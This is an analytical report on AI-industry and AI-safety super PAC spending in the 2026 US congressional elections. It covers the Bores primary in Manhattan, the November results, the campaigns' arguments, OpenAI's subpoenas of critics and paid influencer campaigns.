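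Guardrails Alliance mostly attacks candidates backed by its rival, Leading the Future. In October it announced $1.2 million in digital and streaming ads against three such House candidates: the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California. These were its first ad purchases for the general election, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. Some Democrats warned that attacking members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. But a group that never attacked Democrats would give them no reason to refuse the industry's money.

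Two Democratic strategists, Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, founded Tomorrow Together in September 2026 to use AI as a campaign issue against Republicans. The group spent $4 million against four House Republicans, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), and another $2.5 million against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026).

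These two campaigns account for the $6.5 million in midterm spending that Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. After the elections, the group started a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI. The group's aims overlap with those of Public First, but it also wants an electoral advantage for one party. That partisan goal could make it harder to get 60 Senate votes for a federal AI law.

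Some donors give directly to candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he had watched crypto money shape candidates' positions in 2024 and did not want AI companies to do the same. He has given to both Democrats and Republicans. Other donors told her they cared less about party or particular policies than about industry money scaring candidates into silence. Fairshake's success therefore helped motivate donors who now fund opposition to Leading the Future.

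### Unnamed donors

The best-supported criticism concerns donor secrecy. By April 2026, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Because of Anthropic's restriction, this money had to come from other donors, none of whom the group has named. Only six people had given directly to the super PACs and so appeared in FEC filings, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. They included two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, and others with ties to effective altruism and the AI safety community around San Francisco.

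Leading the Future's 501(c)(4) arm, Build American AI, also has unnamed donors, but it receives money from the network's super PAC rather than giving it money. Voters can therefore learn more about who paid for Leading the Future's election advertising than about who paid for Public First's, but neither side discloses all the donors behind its issue advertising. Transformer added that Leading the Future's openness has limits, since Brockman gives in a "personal capacity" while OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections.

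Transformer found the secrecy ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had given $500,000, the most of any named individual donor at that point. He replied that using a non-profit in this way "seems pretty standard" and said that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. The practice is legal and common, but it can keep voters from knowing who is paying for an advertisement. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors.

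### Anthropic's interest in the rules

Critics of Anthropic's political spending object that the company may be paying for rules that suit it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic replied in February that effective rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

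The reply is persuasive on the duties, because in July Anthropic called for independent testing, civil penalties and a government power to block dangerous models, all of which would apply to its own products. The reply is weaker on trade, because the same announcement supported tighter export controls on chips and action against "distillation attacks", both of which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic justifies these measures on national-security grounds, and they may be good policy, but they also serve its commercial interests.

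Campaign-finance reformers care less about which rules a company wants. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic and OpenAI together among the companies and investors that have given more than $180 million to "industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups". The centre objects to a handful of wealthy donors having this much influence over elections, which applies to both networks. But its combined total does not show that the two networks spent millions against each other.

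### Advertisements about other subjects

Both networks also run ads about subjects other than the AI rules they want. Leading the Future planned messages about economic opportunity and immigration that might not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A Republican consultant defended this as "trying to be helpful in a campaign".

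Public First's advertisement about Gottheimer mentioned AI safeguards, but another praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's safety online, a more popular cause than preventing catastrophic risk. Public First has less excuse than its rival for campaigning on other issues, since Carson argues that the public already agrees with him and that he therefore needs less money.

### Effective altruism and a Carson campaign

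Opponents also point to the donors' shared philosophy. Curi reported that in September 2026 allies of Trump began attacking Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism. A common belief about AI risk helps explain why people would fund campaigns for rules that bring them no profit. It also means a small group with unusual views can have disproportionate influence.

Many of these donors became rich by working in AI early and are now funding efforts to regulate the industry. Some safety advocates say they are "not capital constrained", according to McHugh's November 2026 Politico article *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could make its employees even richer.

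McHugh reported that Carson was likely to run for president in 2028, citing two people who knew his plans. Puck had first reported that large AI safety donor groups were urging him to run. Many of the people encouraging him identify as effective altruists, and they are betting that AI will become the central issue of the election. One source, who knew of Carson's conversations with donors, said he was best placed to use the community's money.

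Carson has not served in Congress since 2005 or in government since 2016. His ties to Anthropic might not reassure voters who want stricter rules, because Politico's polling found that Americans barely distinguish the company from other AI developers. His network also spent millions supporting Republicans, which rivals in a Democratic primary could use against him. One of McHugh's sources called the campaign a "keyhole shot" and stressed that Carson had not made a final decision.

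## The 2026 elections: the Bores primary and the November results

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries. Sledge, who analysed federal records for The Intercept, found that $21.3 million of this (42%) went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent in his favour. Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator who also supported AI rules. Both networks then spent far less on the general election of 3 November.

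### Leading the Future's first target

New York's 12th district, which covers upper and midtown Manhattan, is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country, so the winner of its Democratic primary was almost sure of a seat in Congress. Its representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. On 17 November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's edge in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores replied that if companies fear regulators who understand their business, "they are telling on themselves", Common Dreams reported.

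Bores and his supporters believed that the network wanted to make an example of him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, said this was why he paid to help Bores. Molly White, who tracks the super PACs' spending, told Michigan Public (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send "a message to other candidates". Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group, Chamber of Progress, had opposed the RAISE Act, similarly told Rogelberg (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026) that the network was warning politicians not to lead a push for AI rules without the industry's input.

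The timing of the spending fits this explanation. Leading the Future says it supports the RAISE Act as enacted, and according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. But Bores gave up that version in December 2025, before the network spent most of its roughly $8 million. By then the money could no longer change the bill, but it could still keep its author out of Congress, where he might have written a stricter federal law, and show other legislators the risk of doing what he had done.

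### The Palantir advertisements

Think Big, the network's committee for Democratic races, spent nearly $120,000 on an attack advertisement in December 2025. It then spent $326,000 on a new one for television and the internet, according to City & State (2026). This advertisement concerned Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE's operations in New York had angered many on the left. *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, by Wright for CNN, describes a version in which an image of Bores's LinkedIn page appears and the narrator says that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech".

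Think Big was following Fairshake's method of attacking a candidate on whatever subject will sway voters. Manhattan Democrats were unlikely to turn against Bores for regulating AI companies, but they might if they thought he had helped ICE. The accusation was strange coming from this network, because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. His known gift went to the network's Republican committee, not to Think Big.

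Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter that accused it of "false and defamatory statements" for claiming he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE". Think Big did not back down. By his own account, Bores left Palantir during Trump's first term because he was concerned about its immigration work. Nobody disputes that he worked there, but Palantir has many customers, so Think Big's claim is fair only if he worked on ICE's tools himself.

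Bores made the advertisements' funders a campaign issue. He presented himself as the author of the country's strongest AI safety law and said the race had begun with "AI megadonors pledging $10 million to stop me". He also warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. This gave him a message that few candidates for an open House seat have, and the attacks brought him national attention.

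In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin supports strict AI rules and did not cite a poll, but Leading the Future's own polling in March also showed Bores far behind the leader. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to the summary of Sledge's article in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

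Bores's rivals also used the money against him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told him in a debate, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two strategists, said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Bores answered that the contest was between two ideologies, not two companies.

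Vlasto's description was partly right. Larsen had invested in Anthropic, and some of its employees had donated to Public First's super PACs. But Anthropic had barred the network from spending the company's own donations on elections. Brad Carson, Public First's co-founder, told Newsday that his side had raised $30 million from non-profit organisations before Anthropic gave it $20 million. He didn't name the organisations, so outsiders cannot check how much of the money came from people connected with the company.

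### The money for Bores and the polls

Leading the Future spent about $8 million attacking Bores, but the attacks also helped his supporters raise more than that. By early March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against him, and the groups supporting him had spent $602,208. By the end of the primary, Public First's Democratic committee alone had spent nearly $13.2 million. Larsen pledged another $3.5 million and said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI’s threats", although Leading the Future's money came from Greg Brockman and investors, not from the company. Reporters' totals for both sides range from $21.3 million to $27 million, partly because some include allied groups and others count only the two networks.

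In March, both networks gave Transformer their polls for *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, and the results were far apart. The table compares the polls with the outcome.

| Candidate | Public First Action's poll, March | Leading the Future's poll, March | Result, 23 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | Second |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | Won with 39% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | Distant third |
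| George Conway | 13% | 13% | Lost |

Carson took his side's poll as proof that the attacks had failed. Each network had a reason to release a poll that made its spending look effective. The two polls differ most on Lasher, the eventual winner. A third poll, for Conway's campaign, was closer to Leading the Future's, with Schlossberg at 25% and Bores at 11%.

Many voters had not settled on any of the four main candidates. In Public First Action's poll, 30% of respondents were undecided or preferred someone else, compared with 47% in Leading the Future's. Bettors in prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead. They may have given more weight than the pollsters could to his endorsements, which many voters had probably not yet heard about.

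### Why Lasher won

Lasher had worked for Nadler almost a decade earlier, and Nadler endorsed him as his successor, as did Governor Hochul and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC that Bloomberg supported spent $10 million promoting Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. That was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Together, the two groups spent about $18 million in ways that hurt Bores, and most of that money had nothing to do with AI.

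Voters who cared about AI rules could also choose Lasher over Bores without giving up much, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a temporary halt to building data centres. Carson said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". Carson had a reason to say this, since his side might lose the race, but Lasher's record supports it. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

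NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Asked about Bores's defeat, Vlasto said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the result. Kovacevich thought Public First had fallen short as well, because it had wanted to be able to say it had elected a prominent champion of AI regulation.

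If Leading the Future's advertisements cost Bores the few thousand votes he needed, they kept him out of Congress. But the member who will hold the seat co-sponsored the same bill, so the change in Congress is small. The network's main gain, if it made one, is that other politicians may now be more cautious. Later that evening Bores told his supporters that he had not entered the race "to make a point about AI".

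Results in Utah on the same day provided contrary evidence. Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won his Republican primary for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PACs and the wealthy technology donors behind them. The Republican representative Blake Moore also won, although his opponent, Karianne Lisonbee, had made his position on a large data-centre project a central issue. Moore had emphasised the national-security value of data centres and asked for local people to have a say over water and other resources, without opposing the project or promising to let it go ahead unconditionally.

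### The other primaries

Outside New York, most of each network's candidates won. By CNBC's count at the end of June, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

These success rates are weak evidence of the advertising's effect. Kovacevich pointed out that the AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. In May, Leading the Future promised $2 million for Republican Senate primaries in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, according to Fox News (2026). Its candidates, Julia Letlow, Kurt Alme and Kevin Hern, all had Trump's endorsement, and Letlow and Hern were already the front-runners.

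The network announced another $750,000 for House primaries in California and Washington state. One beneficiary was Jay Obernolte, a sitting member whom the network called one of its "proven legislative champions". Two days after his primary, he released the draft federal law that would have barred state laws on AI development for three years. The money is better understood as support for a politician who already works on the network's main goal, since a safe incumbent like Obernolte probably does not need it to win.

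Advertising could matter more in open seats, where voters know little about the candidates. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, so the same money can reach a larger share of the electorate. Leading the Future used this opportunity in several states:

- In Illinois it spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, a Democrat who defeated several left-wing opponents, Fox News reported.
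- In North Carolina it spent at least $100,000 on advertisements for Laurie Buckhout, who won a crowded Republican primary.
- In Texas its Republican committee, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Gober won the Republican nomination. The Texas Tribune noted that the advertisement didn't mention AI and referred only to technology investment in Texas that would help "defeat China".

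Public First's most successful primary was in North Carolina, where its Democratic committee spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. In March she narrowly beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Leading the Future, which disagreed with Public First about AI law, also often backed established politicians against insurgents.

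By August, a project that monitors the industry's super PACs had collected more than 175 of their advertisements for federal and state candidates. Its researchers found that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Advertising for state candidates was concentrated in eight states, including California, Texas, Florida and Illinois.

### The retreat before November

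In July the networks seemed likely to spend more. Leading the Future still had about $31 million after the June primaries, and Axios expected the largest spending to come in the months before November. Carson told CNBC that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the elections, but it ended up supporting 17 congressional candidates. His target may have included state races, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

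Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on the primaries. By 26 October it had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny. Using independent ratings of how close each race was, Sledge found that only 5% of both networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The rest had gone to primaries or to candidates who were almost certain to win in November.

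Sledge's sources blamed the retreat on AI's unpopularity, but Leading the Future's explanation was that money achieves more in primaries, where it can make candidates better known and influence their approach to AI policy, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch article.

The two explanations are compatible. If an industry's support has become a liability in close races, a network has more reason to help candidates early and then stop. Lack of money does not explain the retreat well. Brockman had cancelled a second $25 million gift and Ron Conway, another donor, had said he would not give again, but Leading the Future still had more than four times as much in the bank as it had spent on the general election.

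The 5% figure is also a little out of date, because Sledge published it on 29 October, while the network's largest general-election campaign was still under way. In the last weeks before the vote, American Mission and Building the Future, the network's new committee for candidates who favour data centres, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. This is about 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in the whole cycle, according to figures from White's tracker reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The final share for contested races was therefore probably higher than 5%, though still small.

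### The results on 3 November

The Republicans lost heavily in the elections. Their Senate super PAC, the Senate Leadership Fund, spent more than $558 million and lost all five races it spent most on, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, mostly on losing candidates. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. AI money went to losing candidates in several races, but so did most other Republican money.

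According to a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit republished, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. (Michael Bloomberg, who helped Lasher, owns the news agency.) Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time, including the Senate race in Mississippi. The Associated Press declared the Democrat, Scott Colom, the winner there on 11 November, according to NPR's *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi Senate race* (2026). He beat Cindy Hyde-Smith, the Republican senator whom Leading the Future supported, by a few thousand votes. The Bloomberg article did not name the other race, so the network's final total is 41 or 42 out of 48.

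Leading the Future's success rate is therefore at least 85%, compared with 59% for Public First. But Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. A group that supported 40 certain winners and eight losers would have a success rate of 83% even if its spending changed no votes. Public First's rate is lower partly because several of its Republican candidates lost. Stan reported that in the closest races, most Republicans whom either network supported lost.

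The table shows some of the winners and losers for whom reporters have published figures. The sums come from NDTV Profit, UA.News, Stan and Miller, and Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

| Candidate | Office | Spending in the candidate's favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican | Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million, Leading the Future network | Lost |
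| Aaron Flint, Republican | House, Montana | $590,428, Leading the Future network | Lost |
| Byron Donalds, Republican | Governor, Florida | More than $2 million, Leading the Future network | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | House, Florida | More than $300,000 in the primaries, Leading the Future network | Won |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat | House, California | $3 million to a committee supporting him, Public First | Won |
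| Valerie Foushee, Democrat | House, North Carolina | More than $1.6 million in the primary, Public First | Won |

Graham's defeat was Leading the Future's most expensive loss in a close race. Trump, who won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, had chosen her for the seat. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for phone-free schools and stronger online protections for children. Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". Andrews will be the first Democrat to represent the state in the Senate in more than two decades.

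One race cannot show that much. Andrews did make data centres an issue, and the late AI money failed to save a Republican in a Republican state. But Republicans also lost in places where data centres played little part. In Mississippi, which Trump won by 23 points, Colom campaigned mainly on the cost of living. His most widely seen advertisement mocked Hyde-Smith for telling people worried about beef prices that there were "so many other proteins to choose from". *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, attributed his win to Mississippi's large Black population, discontent with the economy and Hyde-Smith's mistakes. Leading the Future's support for her seems to have made little difference.

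In California the Democratic representative Jimmy Gomez, another of Leading the Future's candidates, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Guardrails Alliance, the pro-regulation group that attacks the network's candidates, had spent a combined total of more than $1 million opposing Gomez and Flint, and $300,000 supporting Gonzalez-Torres. Laurie Buckhout, whom Leading the Future had helped through a crowded primary in March, also lost in November in the swing to the Democrats.

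Two experienced legislators who support AI rules, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado's 8th district, won seats in the House. Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI law and made his work on AI central to his campaign. Unlike Bores, both won with Public First's support. Public First also supported Republican representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

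Some of the politicians Leading the Future helped do not share its aims. Byron Donalds publicly backed state AI regulation after the network had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, was closer to the network's position and wanted federal legislation to preserve American innovation. McAdams could vote for a federal framework that is stricter than the network wants.

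### What voters thought about AI

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of respondents said that AI would do society more harm than good. No party wins two-thirds of the national vote, so many Republican voters must have agreed. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters had said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The two polls worded their questions differently, and the exit poll covered only people who had voted, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how much opinion changed over the year.

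Voters worry more about some effects of AI than others. A Fox News poll in the spring found that 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt American jobs and 21% thought it helped. People were much less negative about their own lives, which 30% thought AI hurt and 26% thought it helped. Most Republicans took a positive view of AI, while Democrats and independents were much more likely to think it harmful.

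People can dislike AI without basing their vote on it, so an exit poll that measures only whether voters think AI is harmful cannot show whether it decided anyone's vote. Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it still ranked only 29th. Rogelberg reported this in June, before the summer's cyberattacks by AI systems and some of the fights over data centres, so AI may have ranked higher by November.

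Ballot measures are more direct evidence of voters' views on data centres than candidate elections are. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. Bloomberg counted 43 cities that voted to restrict them. But local people may object to a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity prices and have no opinion on safety rules for the most powerful models. Opposition to data centres helps the campaign for frontier AI rules only if politicians treat the two as one issue.

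Several successful Democrats did connect them. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown in Ohio appealed to unease about data centres, and Miller and colleagues list a candidate in Wisconsin and three in Pennsylvania who did the same. Some Republicans also thought the subject had hurt their party. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist whose firm works on technology policy, said the polling and results made it hard to deny that AI had played a part. She added that "beat China", a theme in Leading the Future's advertising for Gober, "did not resonate at all" in the places where Republicans most needed it.

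## What the campaigns said

Opponents of AI safety rules routinely warned about China, an argument Joynes thought had failed with voters, and made claims about start-ups and open models. They also attacked the people who wanted the rules. Both super PAC networks' election ads were mostly about other subjects.

### China, start-ups and open models

The strongest version of the China argument starts from the premise that AI will shape military power and economic growth, which would give the country with the best models an advantage over its rivals. American state laws do little to bind developers in China, so a rule that delayed an American model by six months would shrink the American lead without making Chinese models safer.

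The strength of this argument depends on how long a law delays a release. SB 53 and New York's final RAISE Act do not require an official to approve a model, so the delay should be small. The release bans in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, and the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model, could delay an American company, but only if its model posed an unusually serious risk.

A sample social media script from Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit arm, had the speaker worry that China could get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs, according to a WIRED article excerpted in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). A law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan has no obvious effect on whether Chinese companies collect data about American children.

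The argument about start-ups rests on fixed costs. A company with ten employees needs much the same legal advice to understand a law as a company with ten thousand, and investors who can't predict the rules may invest elsewhere. This is a fair objection to many of the state AI bills that CCIA counted in 2025, since a start-up that sells a recruitment tool can fall under a law on hiring discrimination, but it is a poor one to the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on large developers.

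Supporters of open models argue that anyone can inspect and adapt them, which helps universities and small companies and makes both less dependent on a few large suppliers. They also feared that legal liability would stop developers from publishing such models. That fear was partly justified for SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, but California's and New York's current laws do not ban publishing any model. Safety advocates also face a difficulty, because a published safety plan does not stop users from removing an open model's safeguards.

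### "Doomers", billionaires and regulatory capture

In a post on X on 14 October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. Sacks called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reported that the administration's frustration with the company had been building for months.

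Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

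The history of the bills contradicts Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for them. Scott Wiener outlined SB 1047 in 2023, and Anthropic's best-known contribution was a request to weaken its enforcement. Colorado passed its AI law in 2024. Anthropic did lobby for SB 53, but that law exempts most of the start-ups Sacks said he was defending.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic has something to gain from regulation is better supported, but having something to gain doesn't make the company's fears insincere. The Los Angeles Times noted that its founders left OpenAI because they thought OpenAI had become less focused on safety. They left more than two years before Wiener outlined the first state bill on frontier AI.

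Other critics used the word "doomer", a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Philip Dowdell's November 2026 investigation for Model Republic, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money over more than a year to promote mostly pro-industry articles, in at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the administration was right about China and AI chips. Attacks on "AI doomers" also appeared, and only three of the promoted articles favoured caution or safety.

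Dowdell identified the campaigns by their links. Each influencer's shortened link passed through the same tracking address before it reached the article, and many of the final addresses listed a marketing firm, Urban Legend, as the source of the visitor. Under an archived version of its terms, the firm pays creators for the clicks or sign-ups they generate. The links and terms are good evidence that Urban Legend organised the posts, though Dowdell published no record of payments for them. The firm declined to comment.

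The evidence about who hired Urban Legend is much weaker. One post carried an advertising label and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a non-profit linked to Sacks. Several defended Nvidia's chip sales to China, but Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* notes that nothing conclusively links the company to the campaigns. The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI safety and criticizes OpenAI, publishes Model Republic.

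The campaigns probably had more than one sponsor. Some attacked OpenAI, whose president helps fund Build American AI's parent network. Others defended selling advanced chips to China while Build American AI was paying influencers to warn about Chinese progress. Supporters of the sales say the two positions are consistent, because the sales keep American chips dominant in the world market.

Leading the Future attacked Bores by pointing to safety advocates' wealthy donors. One of its advertisements cited Sam Bankman-Fried's support for him and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent $100,000 to help Bores in his first Assembly race in 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times. But a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud long before Bores sent developers a draft of the RAISE Act, and the spending does not show that Bankman-Fried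 influenced the bill.

The broader claim that a few rich people fund the safety movement is partly true, since Dustin Moskovitz's foundation and Vitalik Buterin have given it money. Their gifts increased the number of advocates and their access to lawmakers, but they do not show that the donors dictated what the advocates said or that the groups act as one organisation. The label "billionaire-funded" applies equally to Leading the Future, whose funders include the billionaires Andreessen and Horowitz.

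The Midas Project has also accused Leading the Future of being behind a fake news site, which used AI bots posing as reporters to gather damaging material on safety advocates and watchdogs. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, repeated the accusation in May 2026. Both groups oppose Leading the Future.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI used a lawsuit brought against it by Elon Musk to find out who funded its critics. Musk, who helped to found the company, objected to its plan to become a for-profit business. OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

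Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 and helped draft SB 53. In early August, OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his door with his subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The blogger thezvi, who sides with Encode, includes Calvin's account in *OpenAI #15*.

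OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* in The Verge. Calvin said the documents about Musk did not exist, because Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them".

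Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had inserted itself into the case by filing a brief. He said that OpenAI wanted "transparency around their involvement and funding" and called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". Ray Seilie, a litigator, told NBC News that OpenAI could have made even more demanding requests, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, as saying that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them".

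OpenAI's explanation fits the questions about Musk. If he had secretly funded a public campaign against the company's restructuring, that could have mattered in court. The explanation fits the request about SB 53 less well, because the bill dealt with safety plans and incident reports, not OpenAI's corporate structure. Messages about the bill might have revealed a hidden donor, but OpenAI could have asked about donors without asking how Encode had lobbied. The legislature was still considering SB 53 when the subpoenas arrived, and Calvin did not discuss them publicly in detail until Newsom had signed the bill.

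The subpoenas put pressure on small organisations, though none of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Encode, which had three employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

Calvin also said that OpenAI had asked Newsom to "gut" SB 53 by exempting companies that work with the federal government on evaluating AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Kwon denied Calvin's allegations. As enacted, SB 53 makes a narrower concession to federal standards that covers only incident reports.

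### Build American AI and paid influencers

Build American AI promoted the industry's policy arguments to the public. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker* reports that the group opposes state AI rules and has urged Congress to adopt the White House framework of March 2026. Its head, Nathan Leamer, used to be a vice-president at Targeted Victory, the firm of Leading the Future's strategist Zac Moffatt. The group's legal president had also worked there, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

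The group has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. By early March 2026 it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on Google and Meta advertisements that asked people for their contact details, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. That is roughly a dollar per claimed supporter. The advertisements drew 10 million to 12 million views and asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and to "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home".

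Most of the people on the list are probably real, but joining took little more than filling in a web form. Some may have misunderstood what they were supporting. One advertisement read "Congress must act now", which could appeal to someone who wants strict rules, but the group's template letter to legislators read "let’s clear away unnecessary regulations". Brad Carson of the rival Public First Action dismissed the list as "vaporware", a product that a company advertises but never delivers.

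The list can still help with lobbying. Stand With Crypto, the group Coinbase founded, organised supporters who called and visited members of Congress, which made the industry's wishes look like those of ordinary voters. Transformer expected Build American AI to follow the same plan. It also noted that Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", although its only named donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion.

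Build American AI also paid influencers to deliver its message in their own voices. According to the WIRED article, the marketing agency SM4 offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat. Taylor Lorenz, who wrote the article, learned of the campaign when SM4 invited her to take part, and several other creators confirmed the details.

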